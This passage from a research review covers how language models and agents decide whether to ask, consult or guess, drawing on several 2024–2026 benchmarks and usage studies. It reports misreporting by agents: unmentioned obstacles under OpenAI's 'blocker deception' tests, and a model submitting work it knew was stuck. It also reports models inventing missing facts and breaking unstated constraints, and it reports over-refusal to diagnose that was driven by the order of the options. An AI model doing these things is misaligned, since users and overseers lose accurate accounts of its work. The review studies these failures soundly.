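In separate arithmetic tests, all seven models identified the stated cost at least 97% of the time and picked the larger of two numbers at least 98% of the time. But when they had to combine an accuracy and a cost to choose the better option, they were right on only 58.5–69.0% of trials. Always giving the same reply would score 50%. When the prompt gave the expected scores for both options, they were right on 83–99.7% of trials.

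Wording that should have made no difference changed how often the models consulted the expert. Adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points deducted, raised the consultation rate of five of the seven models by up to 23 percentage points, possibly because any mention of waiting drew attention to the expert. Putting a table of expected scores into the exam prompt also caused a problem, lowering the accuracy of the models' own answers by 6 to 36 percentage points in three models tested on science questions.

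Pathak and Krishna found a similar insensitivity to cost in open models that accept images. When given the robot's decision, the models asked equally often despite a fourfold change in the cost of a question. In a related test, models refused to diagnose the problem 78–100% of the time in three combinations of model and failure type. These refusals were largely a response to the order of the options rather than a sign of caution, since moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the start cut the rate to 0–6%.

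DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either act on each one or pass the decision to a person. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. The accuracy at which a model would pass on half of its decisions was an estimated 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, while two models passed on most decisions regardless of the accuracy. Since these prompts didn't mention costs, none of the thresholds was wrong, but a company that replaced one model with another could unintentionally change how often it interrupts its staff.

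When the prompt said that a mistake was four times as bad as involving a person, the models should have handed over to a person any decision on which their accuracy was below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 76% of the time with minimal reasoning and 87% with more. Stating this ratio hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, until it could also reason, which raised its share of right choices from 64% to 79%. This suggests that some of the failures You and colleagues found come from making models decide without reasoning first.

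### Training and outside rules

You et al. also trained three of their models on the decision, using three methods. On new questions with costs in the range used for training, the average loss from choosing the worse option fell by 59–87%. But the models became less consistent. Given three offers with the same expected score, they made mixed choices 5–10% of the time before training and 11–31% after. This may matter less than it seems, because a model that ignores the terms and always consults is perfectly consistent. A bigger concern is that one model, SmolLM3-3B, made worse choices than before training when the waiting cost was higher than any used in training.

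Using the rule to decide for the models raised their scores. In a separate task, eight models answered trivia questions or consulted a stronger model that was right 64% of the time. You et al. kept all the answers fixed and used the rule to choose between each model's answer and the stronger model's. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A simpler rule that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question did just as well, so the gain came almost entirely from taking the costs into account. Pathak and Krishna likewise recommend basing a robot's decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs rather than the model's reported confidence.

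### An expert is not a user

Consulting an expert for points differs from asking users what they meant, because the expert supplies facts and may get them wrong, while users normally know what they meant. The robot in Pathak and Krishna's study asks a person what caused a failure, which is also a question of fact.

The expert test also supplies every number the rule needs. In conversation, nobody tells the model how likely its guess is to be right, how much a mistake would matter or how annoying a question would be. Even a trained model can do much worse when one of these numbers is missing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught Qwen3.5-9B to write out the rule's calculation, and it then chose almost perfectly. When they removed the stated accuracy, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It was then right on only 48–68% of decisions when a mistake counted four times as much as involving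 a person.

Most importantly, the expert was one of five listed options, so a model could get help by picking a digit. In ordinary conversation, a model has to ask without being offered the option, and it mostly doesn't. Models may consult too much in the first setting and too little in the second because they respond more to how a prompt presents the option of asking than to what asking is worth. But no study has yet shown that the same models do both for that reason.

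Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested something closer to the real decision, because their simulated users made ambiguous requests and could explain what they meant. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly to whether a question would help, and they generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Extra reasoning improved models' decisions about whether to pass a prediction to a person when the prompt stated the costs, but it didn't lead models to find those costs themselves.

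## Do agents stop to ask during long tasks?

Suppose a manager asks an agent to work out April's payroll from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The task takes dozens of steps, and the manager goes into a meeting. If the agent misunderstands how the company pays overtime, every total that includes overtime will be wrong, and the manager may not find out until the staff complain. In a chat, the same misunderstanding would probably show up in the next reply.

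A long task also gives the agent more ways to answer its own questions. If it doesn't know the name of the attendance file, it can list the folder's contents and will probably recognise the right one. But it can't find out by searching what the manager wants to call the finished spreadsheet. The agent has to tell which questions it can answer itself and which only the manager can answer, and asking the manager may hold up the work until the meeting ends.

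### Removing information from complete tasks

In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether an agent needed to ask a question, because nobody sees what would have happened if it hadn't. Researchers therefore take complete tasks that agents can do and remove some of the information. *LHAW*, from February 2026, did this with three existing collections: office work in a simulated company (including a payroll task like the one above), tasks that need outside tools and data services, and repairs to real software.

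A model first divided each task description into pieces and scored them from 0 to 1 for how much damage a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the right one (guessability). Then

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of the finished spreadsheet scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of the attendance file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find it in the folder. The model then deleted one or two pieces from the request and reworded the rest so that it still read naturally.

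These scores are only guesses about what agents need, so the researchers ran agents on each shortened task several times. They called the gap outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded and the results varied, and benign if every run succeeded. They discarded tasks that had turned into different but complete requests. For example, deleting the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users, so an agent has no reason to ask about it.

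The final set has 285 tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. These categories help judge whether an agent asks when it should. An agent that doesn't ask about the deleted detail on an outcome-critical task has missed a needed question, but asking about it on a benign task is redundant.

### When the gap is in the request

The agents could ask a simulated user questions. This user was a language model that had the deleted details. It answered questions about those details and told the agent to use its own judgement about everything else. The table shows how often agents asked, and how often at least one of three attempts succeeded with and without the simulated user.

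| Model | Tool tasks: runs with a question | Tool tasks: success without / with user | Software repairs: runs with a question | Software repairs: success without / with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% / 74% | 81% | 69% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% / 78% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% / 71% | 11% | 79% / 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% / 72% | 12% | 69% / 73% |
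| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% / 65% | 0% | 73% / 72% |

(Another table in the paper implies 77% rather than 72% for Gemini 3 Pro on the tool tasks.)

On the tool tasks, every model asked in at least half of its runs and gained a lot from the answers. On software repairs, all except GPT-5.2 rarely asked. Sonnet 4.5, for example, asked in 73% of its runs on the tool tasks but only 11% on repairs, so a model's rate of asking on one kind of work is a poor guide to its rate on another. Asking less on repairs was partly reasonable, since agents completed most of them without help. But on the 31 outcome-critical repairs, access to a user raised Sonnet's success rate only from 45% to 48%, while it raised GPT-5.2's from 0% to 71%.

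GPT-5.2's gain may be somewhat inflated. Without a user, its success on the three classes of repair was exactly 0%, 100% and 100%, which suggests the researchers used its own runs to sort the tasks. If so, some of its failures were bad luck, and it would have done better on a second try even without asking.

GPT-5.2 also asked too many questions. A judge model found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained a question, compared with 8–22% for the other models. On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many. The most common fault across all the models was packing several questions into one.

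Gains on the office tasks were much smaller, at 4 to 7 points, even though GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its runs on them. Agents struggled with these tasks even when they had every detail.

In a further test on the tool tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 runs when told that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions. It asked 124 when told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, yet it kept about two thirds of the improvement in partial scores (16.7 points against 25.6). This is more encouraging than You and colleagues' finding that models mostly ignored the stated cost of consulting an expert. However, the executive prompt included a rule for when to ask, whereas You and colleagues left the models to work that out from the numbers.

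### When the gap appears halfway through

In *LHAW*, the gap is in the request from the start. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests gaps that agents mostly discover while working. Each of its 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries, contains three to five of these gaps, called "blockers". One query asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without saying how quick. Another asks for statistics on northern California schools but names southern ones. Claude Opus 4.6's questions resolved 11% of the blockers when it could read the query but not open the database, and 61% when it could do both.

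The agents had a tool for asking a human. Behind it was a language model that compared each question with a list of the blockers. It returned the missing detail if the question was about one of them, and otherwise the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues scored precision, the share of questions that were about a blocker, and recall, the share of blockers that the questions resolved. They combined the two as

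F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks about everything scores badly. If it asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers, its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its F1 is 14.5%.

The table gives results for three of the four models. Success again means at least one success in three attempts.

| Model and task | Success with all details given | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
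|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

(The paper's text gives the best scores as 38% for databases and 12% for software, slightly different from its table.)

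The fall in success makes the agents' questioning look worse than it is. Trinh and colleagues chose blockers that an agent could not guess or look up, so missing even one fails the task. Suppose an agent resolves each of four blockers 61% of the time, independently. It will resolve all four in 0.61⁴ = 14% of attempts, and has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Opus 4.6's actual 39.3% on databases is close to that. Recall is therefore more informative than the success rate, but it is still low, particularly for software. In everyday work, agents could guess many of the details correctly, and a single wrong guess would less often ruin the whole task.

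GPT-5.2 asked most often in *LHAW*, but GPT-5.4 and its relative GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest recall here. These are different models, so the comparison is loose. One likely reason for the difference is that a model may check a request carefully before starting, then stop checking for gaps once it is working. Trinh and colleagues report that the GPT models seldom detected missing information and proceeded on a mistaken assumption.

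By contrast, in 45% of one category of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Su and Cardie found that models answering single questions can similarly recognise ambiguity without asking about it, but here the model had a tool made for asking.

### Goals, context and constraints

The effect of a gap in the instructions depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a complete version of each of 48 tasks and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the information needed to produce it, such as which data source to trust, and the constraints are the limits on what the agent may do. The researchers ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses, for 20,160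 runs in total. A harness is the software around a model that gives it information and carries out its tool calls.

Huang and colleagues scored agents separately on finishing the task and on keeping to its constraints. The table compares tasks that were complete as given with tasks that had something missing.

| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Tokens used |
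|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

Agents mostly failed to finish when they weren't given a goal. Without context, they used 55% more tokens, probably because they were finding and comparing possible sources, and most still didn't finish. Without the constraints, they finished just as often, but every finished run broke at least one of them.

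The test's design partly explains that last result. Huang and colleagues included tools that broke the constraints, for example by opening a protected profile, and then removed the instruction not to use them. It is arguably unfair to mark an agent down for breaking a constraint it was never given. But the result does show why missing constraints are dangerous. The task looks complete without them, so the agent has no obvious reason to stop, as it would if the goal were missing. Similarly, the survey respondents who assumed a lamp counted as furniture saw nothing to ask about.

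Agents did better with the ambiguous versions than with the missing ones, and 25–34% of runs on the ambiguous versions both finished and complied. *LHAW* found the opposite when it compared ways of hiding a detail in the office tasks. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 30% of tasks when the detail was deleted but on only 19% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. The two tests probably use different kinds of vagueness. Huang and colleagues' ambiguous versions often leave clues to the right reading, while *LHAW* replaces the detail with words that sound like an instruction but contain no information.

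Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. On this estimate, the success rate rises from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, from 19.4% to 29.1% for missing context, and from zero to 3.2% for missing constraints. The last figure suggests that agents asked in only about one in 20 of the runs with missing constraints. The estimates are probably too high, because they assume that a single question gets the agent all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start.

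The harness affected asking more than the model did. Averaged over the incomplete tasks, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% of runs in the other three. The same model may ask often in one company's product and rarely in another's. Success on complete tasks also did not predict success on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success on complete tasks and the lowest on incomplete ones, and accounting for the estimated benefit of answers did not change that order.

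### Which facts would change the plan?

An agent that knows it lacks information still has to work out which information matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning problems such as scheduling vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and some records that are out of date or incomplete. An "operator", either the person who wants the plan or a model playing that person, knows the facts the records lack.

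In one problem, two vehicles take passengers from door to door. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, 10:40. Only the first new deadline changes the best plan. Tang and colleagues call the second a twin, a fact that sounds equally important but makes no difference to the plan.

They used optimisation software to calculate how much each fact matters. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. Any other plan loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. For each fact,

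regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

The regret is the loss that the agent might still incur with the safest plan if it doesn't learn the fact. If the regret is zero, the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be, so asking about it has no value. The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. For vehicle 1's deadline, the regret is 0.353 if the agent has only the records, but 0.007 if it also knows all the other new facts.

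Within 15 messages, agents could ask as many questions as the operator would answer. The table shows what they had learned before submitting a first plan, and how many plans were unworkable at first submission and after up to two revisions.

| Model | Questions per task | Decisive facts learned | Twins learned | First plan unworkable | Last plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
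| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 58% |

When the same models had all the facts from the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information rather than poor planning, although two of the models also had trouble with the larger problems even with all the facts.

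The three models that regularly asked questions learned decisive facts only slightly more often than twins, and with one run on each of 43 tasks, even that difference is uncertain. It disappeared on 17 of the largest problems, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per problem and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins. An agent could in principle do better by first using its planning software to find which changes in the records would upset its plan, then asking about those.

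The rules made asking harder than usual because the operator answered only questions about particular objects. A general question like "any other constraints?" got no information. Tang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from collecting every fact with one question. But if you asked a dispatcher "is anything different today?", they would probably mention the vehicle that has to be back early. Librarians start with open questions for much the same reason. The results show that agents are poor at picking the right details to ask about, but not how they would do with a person who volunteers information.

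GLM-5.3 Flash's results show why the timing of scoring matters. The model asked almost nothing, yet its share of unworkable plans fell from 98% to 58% because it learned from each rejection that something was wrong. If researchers scored only the last plan, it would appear to have done much of what the other models achieved by asking.

### Simulated users are not much like people

Nearly all of these results depend on language models playing the user. To check how realistic this is, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the problems, all with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. People often wrote only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator with the same facts and rules left out that fact in 7% of replies.

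Using a simulated operator instead of people changed the plans less than it changed the conversations. The first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 48% of sessions with the simulated operator. The last plan was unworkable in 8% and 6%, respectively. So the simulated operator made the agent look worse at asking and slightly better at recovering from mistakes, though the second difference is too small to mean much. For the results in the previous table, Tang and colleagues used a simulated operator that they had adjusted to match the human replies. That operator left out the correcting fact 48% of the time.

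Even these people were easier to deal with than many real users, because they had the missing facts on the screen, a check on whether each plan would work, and nothing else to do. But they had no stake in the plan, and someone with real deliveries to schedule might explain a rejection more fully.

Simulated users can also be too stubborn. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), users of coding agents read replays of simulated versions of themselves working with three agents, and marked where the simulation had behaved unlike them. One participant complained that the simulated user kept demanding a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access.

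The simulated users in *LHAW* and *HiL-Bench* have the missing detail and supply it as soon as the agent asks for it. Real users may be away, give half an answer or not know, so asking would probably help agents less than those tests suggest. But a simulated user that replies "irrelevant question" is also less helpful than a colleague who can see what the agent is trying to find out. The comparisons between complete and incomplete tasks are more reliable, because simulated users don't affect how well an agent does when it has every detail from the start.

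### What happens in ordinary use

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 in which real users worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons.

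| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
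| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic measured how often Claude stopped to ask, not whether it should have, so these figures are not directly comparable with the test results, though they look much better. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect the count. Complex tasks also take more steps, so even an agent with a fixed small chance of asking at each step would stop more often on them.

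Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Many of the others were for problems that would block any agent, such as a missing password. Almost a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrected something. Claude could probably have asked a question first in some of those cases, but in others the user may have thought of a detail that no question would have brought up.

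Users were also usually close by. The median stretch of work between messages lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand exceeded 45 minutes. With a user watching, a wrong guess does little harm, as was true for the Builders in the Minecraft game. Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

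Most of the actions agents take also seem to be reversible, which makes going ahead without asking easier to justify. Among nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

As in Shao and colleagues' study, Claude classified the conversations and the researchers could not read them. The clarification data come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Software is unusually easy to check because a user can run it. If an agent guesses wrong while preparing a payroll or a legal summary, the user may not notice until much later.

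### Obstacles that go unreported

An agent that runs into a problem and doesn't ask about it can still report it at the end. If the payroll agent can't find April's salary rates and uses March's, the spreadsheet will look the same as a correct one, but the manager can fix the figures if the agent says so in its final message.

OpenAI now tests for this kind of omission. In November 2026, its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models' safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from two months earlier, lists a test with a broken search tool under the heading of avoiding deceptive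 interactions with users.

"Deception" may be too strong a word for some of these omissions. A model that works around a missing file may leave that out of its summary simply because the summary is short, much as brevity led models to drop stated assumptions in Baan and colleagues' test. Either way, the user doesn't learn about the workaround from the summary.

OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. If an instruction gets a model to mention a missing file, the model had probably already detected the problem. Failures to report obstacles may therefore be easier to fix than failures to ask about missing constraints, because an agent often has no sign that a constraint is missing.

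## Why do models answer instead of asking?

GPT-4o recognised most of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions as ambiguous but hardly ever asked for clarification, so failing to notice ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have looked for other causes in the examples that models learn from, the ratings and tests that shape their training, and the instructions they receive.

### Few examples of asking

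A language model first learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the web. It then learns from example replies, called demonstrations, in supervised fine-tuning. If few of those replies are questions, the model may learn to answer nearly every time.

Shaikh and colleagues found that the assistant asks a question of any kind in only 11.83% of samples from UltraChat, a synthetic collection of demonstrations that developers use to tune open models. That figure includes offers such as "Would you like another example?", so clarifying questions are presumably rarer. For web text, the idea is only a conjecture, and one result counts against it. Before any tuning, Llama 7B asked for clarification about as often as people did, and it asked slightly less often after training on demonstrations.

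Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues measured how often each copy held back from a definite answer when it should have. Training on demonstrations helped with most kinds of unanswerable question, such as those based on a false premise. But after this training, the models held back much less often when a question lacked necessary context. In the paper's example, a dog owner gives a dose in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, without saying what the dog weighs.

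Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations contained too few requests of this kind. They based this on the general make-up of open training sets and did not test it. If a developer added many such requests with suitable replies and the model still answered, the explanation would be wrong.

### What raters and reward models favour

Preference training often uses a separate program called a reward model, which learns to predict which of two replies raters will choose and gives each reply a score. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly, so the language model can learn the reward model's biases.

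*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a bias in how models express certainty. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, versions without preference training hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while versions with it expressed certainty more often than they hedged. The team also used an open reward model to score different openings for a reply to a question about a capital city. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" −1.86.

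The human choices used to train that reward model showed a much weaker bias. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model may have exaggerated this. Developers usually train reward models so that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

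By this formula, a 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues scored short openings rather than full replies, but it suggests how a slight human preference could become a strong pressure in training.

Later tests found the same bias in other reward models. Every one tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) favoured replies that stated high confidence. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one that led a public ranking and the one that Zhou and colleagues had used. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and compared the scores with a sensible order:

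right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged, the reverse of the correct order. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues also found that much of this was a blanket penalty on hedging. They calculated the average difference between the reward models' internal representations of hedged and plain answers, and subtracted that component before scoring. The reward models then tended to score plain wording higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged wording higher on those they got wrong. This suggests the models already encoded some information about which answers were doubtful, but the penalty had masked it. The models' average accuracy on a general test of reward models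 stayed at 70.1%.

This is good evidence about hedges, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues scored clarifying questions. Fein and colleagues also didn't check whether language models trained with these reward models pick up the bias. The closest evidence on questions comes from Shaikh and colleagues, who found that the preferred replies in one training set contained fewer questions than the rejected ones.

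### Rating one reply at a time

Even unbiased raters could teach a model not to ask if they judge only one reply at a time. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that a clarifying question helps only after the user has replied, and the rater never sees that reply. An attempted answer may look more helpful, even if it is wrong or long-winded. Raters may also misjudge what the original user wanted.

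The *Jungle Book* question shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 60% of raters have the 1967 film in mind and the rest have the 2016 film in mind. Each rater prefers the right answer to a clarifying question, and a clarifying question to the wrong answer. "Sterling Holloway" then beats "Which film do you mean?" in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the answer higher. This kind of rating favours a guess whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Suppose also that having to answer a question first makes a right answer worth a tenth less, and that a wrong guess does no further harm. By the rule for asking, the model should then ask whenever it is less than 90% sure, but it would learn to guess when it is between 50% and 90% sure.

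Herlihy and colleagues present their explanation as a conjecture, but they did show that the situation it concerns is common. An automatic classifier judged over 23% of 600 queries from a public collection of chats severely underspecified, and GPT-4 mostly answered directly or hedged rather than asking a short question. To test the conjecture, one could train two copies of the same model, one on ratings of single replies and the other on ratings that take later turns into account, as *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie likewise blame training that rewards direct answers, but they tested only models that had already been trained.

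Preference training sometimes makes models more cautious. In Tülu 3, it mostly increased abstention, and Jung and colleagues found that tuning made Llama 4 Maverick ask for information or confirmation more often. The effect probably depends on which replies raters see and what they are told to look for.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also judge their models by public tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of these tests reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three tries, it gave three different wrong dates. Students do much the same on exams when they don't know an answer, because guessing is their only chance of scoring.

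Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer also earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses k points instead, guessing earns p − (1 − p)k, which is above zero only when

p > k / (1 + k)

To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test should therefore deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give it as 2, which would put the threshold at about 67%.)

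The table applies this to two imaginary models on a 100-question test. Both know 60 of the answers and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The cautious model says "I don't know" 40 times, while the other guesses 40 times and gets ten right.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
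| 1 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −20 |

The guessing model wins only under the scoring in the first row, but most tests score answers that way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, covering science, mathematics, software repair and other subjects. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, admitting ignorance could score lower than giving an answer with errors.

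These tests give no credit for requests for clarification either. In the earlier rule for asking, this is equivalent to setting the penalty for a question at c = 1, the full value of a right answer. Under that rule, a model should then ask only if a wrong guess does extra harm, which it doesn't on these tests. Tuning a model to do well on them therefore doesn't encourage it to ask, even when a real user could answer the question in two seconds.

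Kalai and colleagues' formal argument covers doubt about facts, not about what the user meant. In their example, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their theory doesn't count this as an error, because nothing in the question or the answer shows that the answer is wrong. The arithmetic still applies if the grader has one reading in mind, but extending it to ambiguous questions goes beyond their argument.

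Kalai and colleagues show what a high-scoring model should do, but not that optimising for test scores made today's models behave as they do, since they trained no models under different marking schemes. If models kept guessing after training that penalised errors, marking would be a weaker explanation. The remedy they propose, stating the penalty in each test question, may also do little without training, since the models that You and colleagues tested mostly ignored the stated costs of consulting an expert.

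### Training models to reason

Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, often by rewarding them when an automatic check finds the final answer correct. This training also favors answering over asking, because a clarifying question never matches the expected answer.

*AbstentionBench* tests the effect most directly. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. The team made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A problem about making snowballs might be reduced to "How long will it take before he has 60 snowballs?"

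Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average when they should have, including in mathematics and science. They often made up the missing facts. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but it abstained no more often, and on some datasets less often.

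The models' written reasoning contained more signs of doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't abstain from answering the unsolvable ones. As with GPT-4o and the ambiguous questions, part of the difficulty seems to be that models detect a problem but don't act on it.

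It is less clear that rewards for correct answers are the cause. The two reasoning models in the main comparison learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, not directly from such rewards. Tülu 3 fits this explanation better, because its abstention fell after a final stage of training that rewarded answers a program could check. *AbstentionBench* also counts caveats and admissions of ignorance as well as clarifying questions, so it measures more than asking. A small model classified the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

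Newer results are mixed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, which supports the *AbstentionBench* result. But in the block puzzle, GPT-5, a reasoning model, asked far more often than the older GPT-4.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

### Early answers that stick

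Once a model has guessed, its guess becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next reply. To study what happens then, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one conversation, the user would first ask "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and later add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

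The team tested 15 models on six kinds of task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction was split across the conversation than when models got it all at once. On database queries, for instance, GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 out of 100. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions hadn't lost much information. A wrong early attempt didn't end the conversation, which continued until the model got the answer right or the user had nothing left to reveal.

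Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on those attempts in later replies. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were on average 33% longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

A further experiment shows that correcting the guess later doesn't fully undo the damage. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

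| How the user gave the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message repeats every piece of the instruction, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it got them as a list at the start. The difference must come from the conversation before that message, including the model's earlier attempts.

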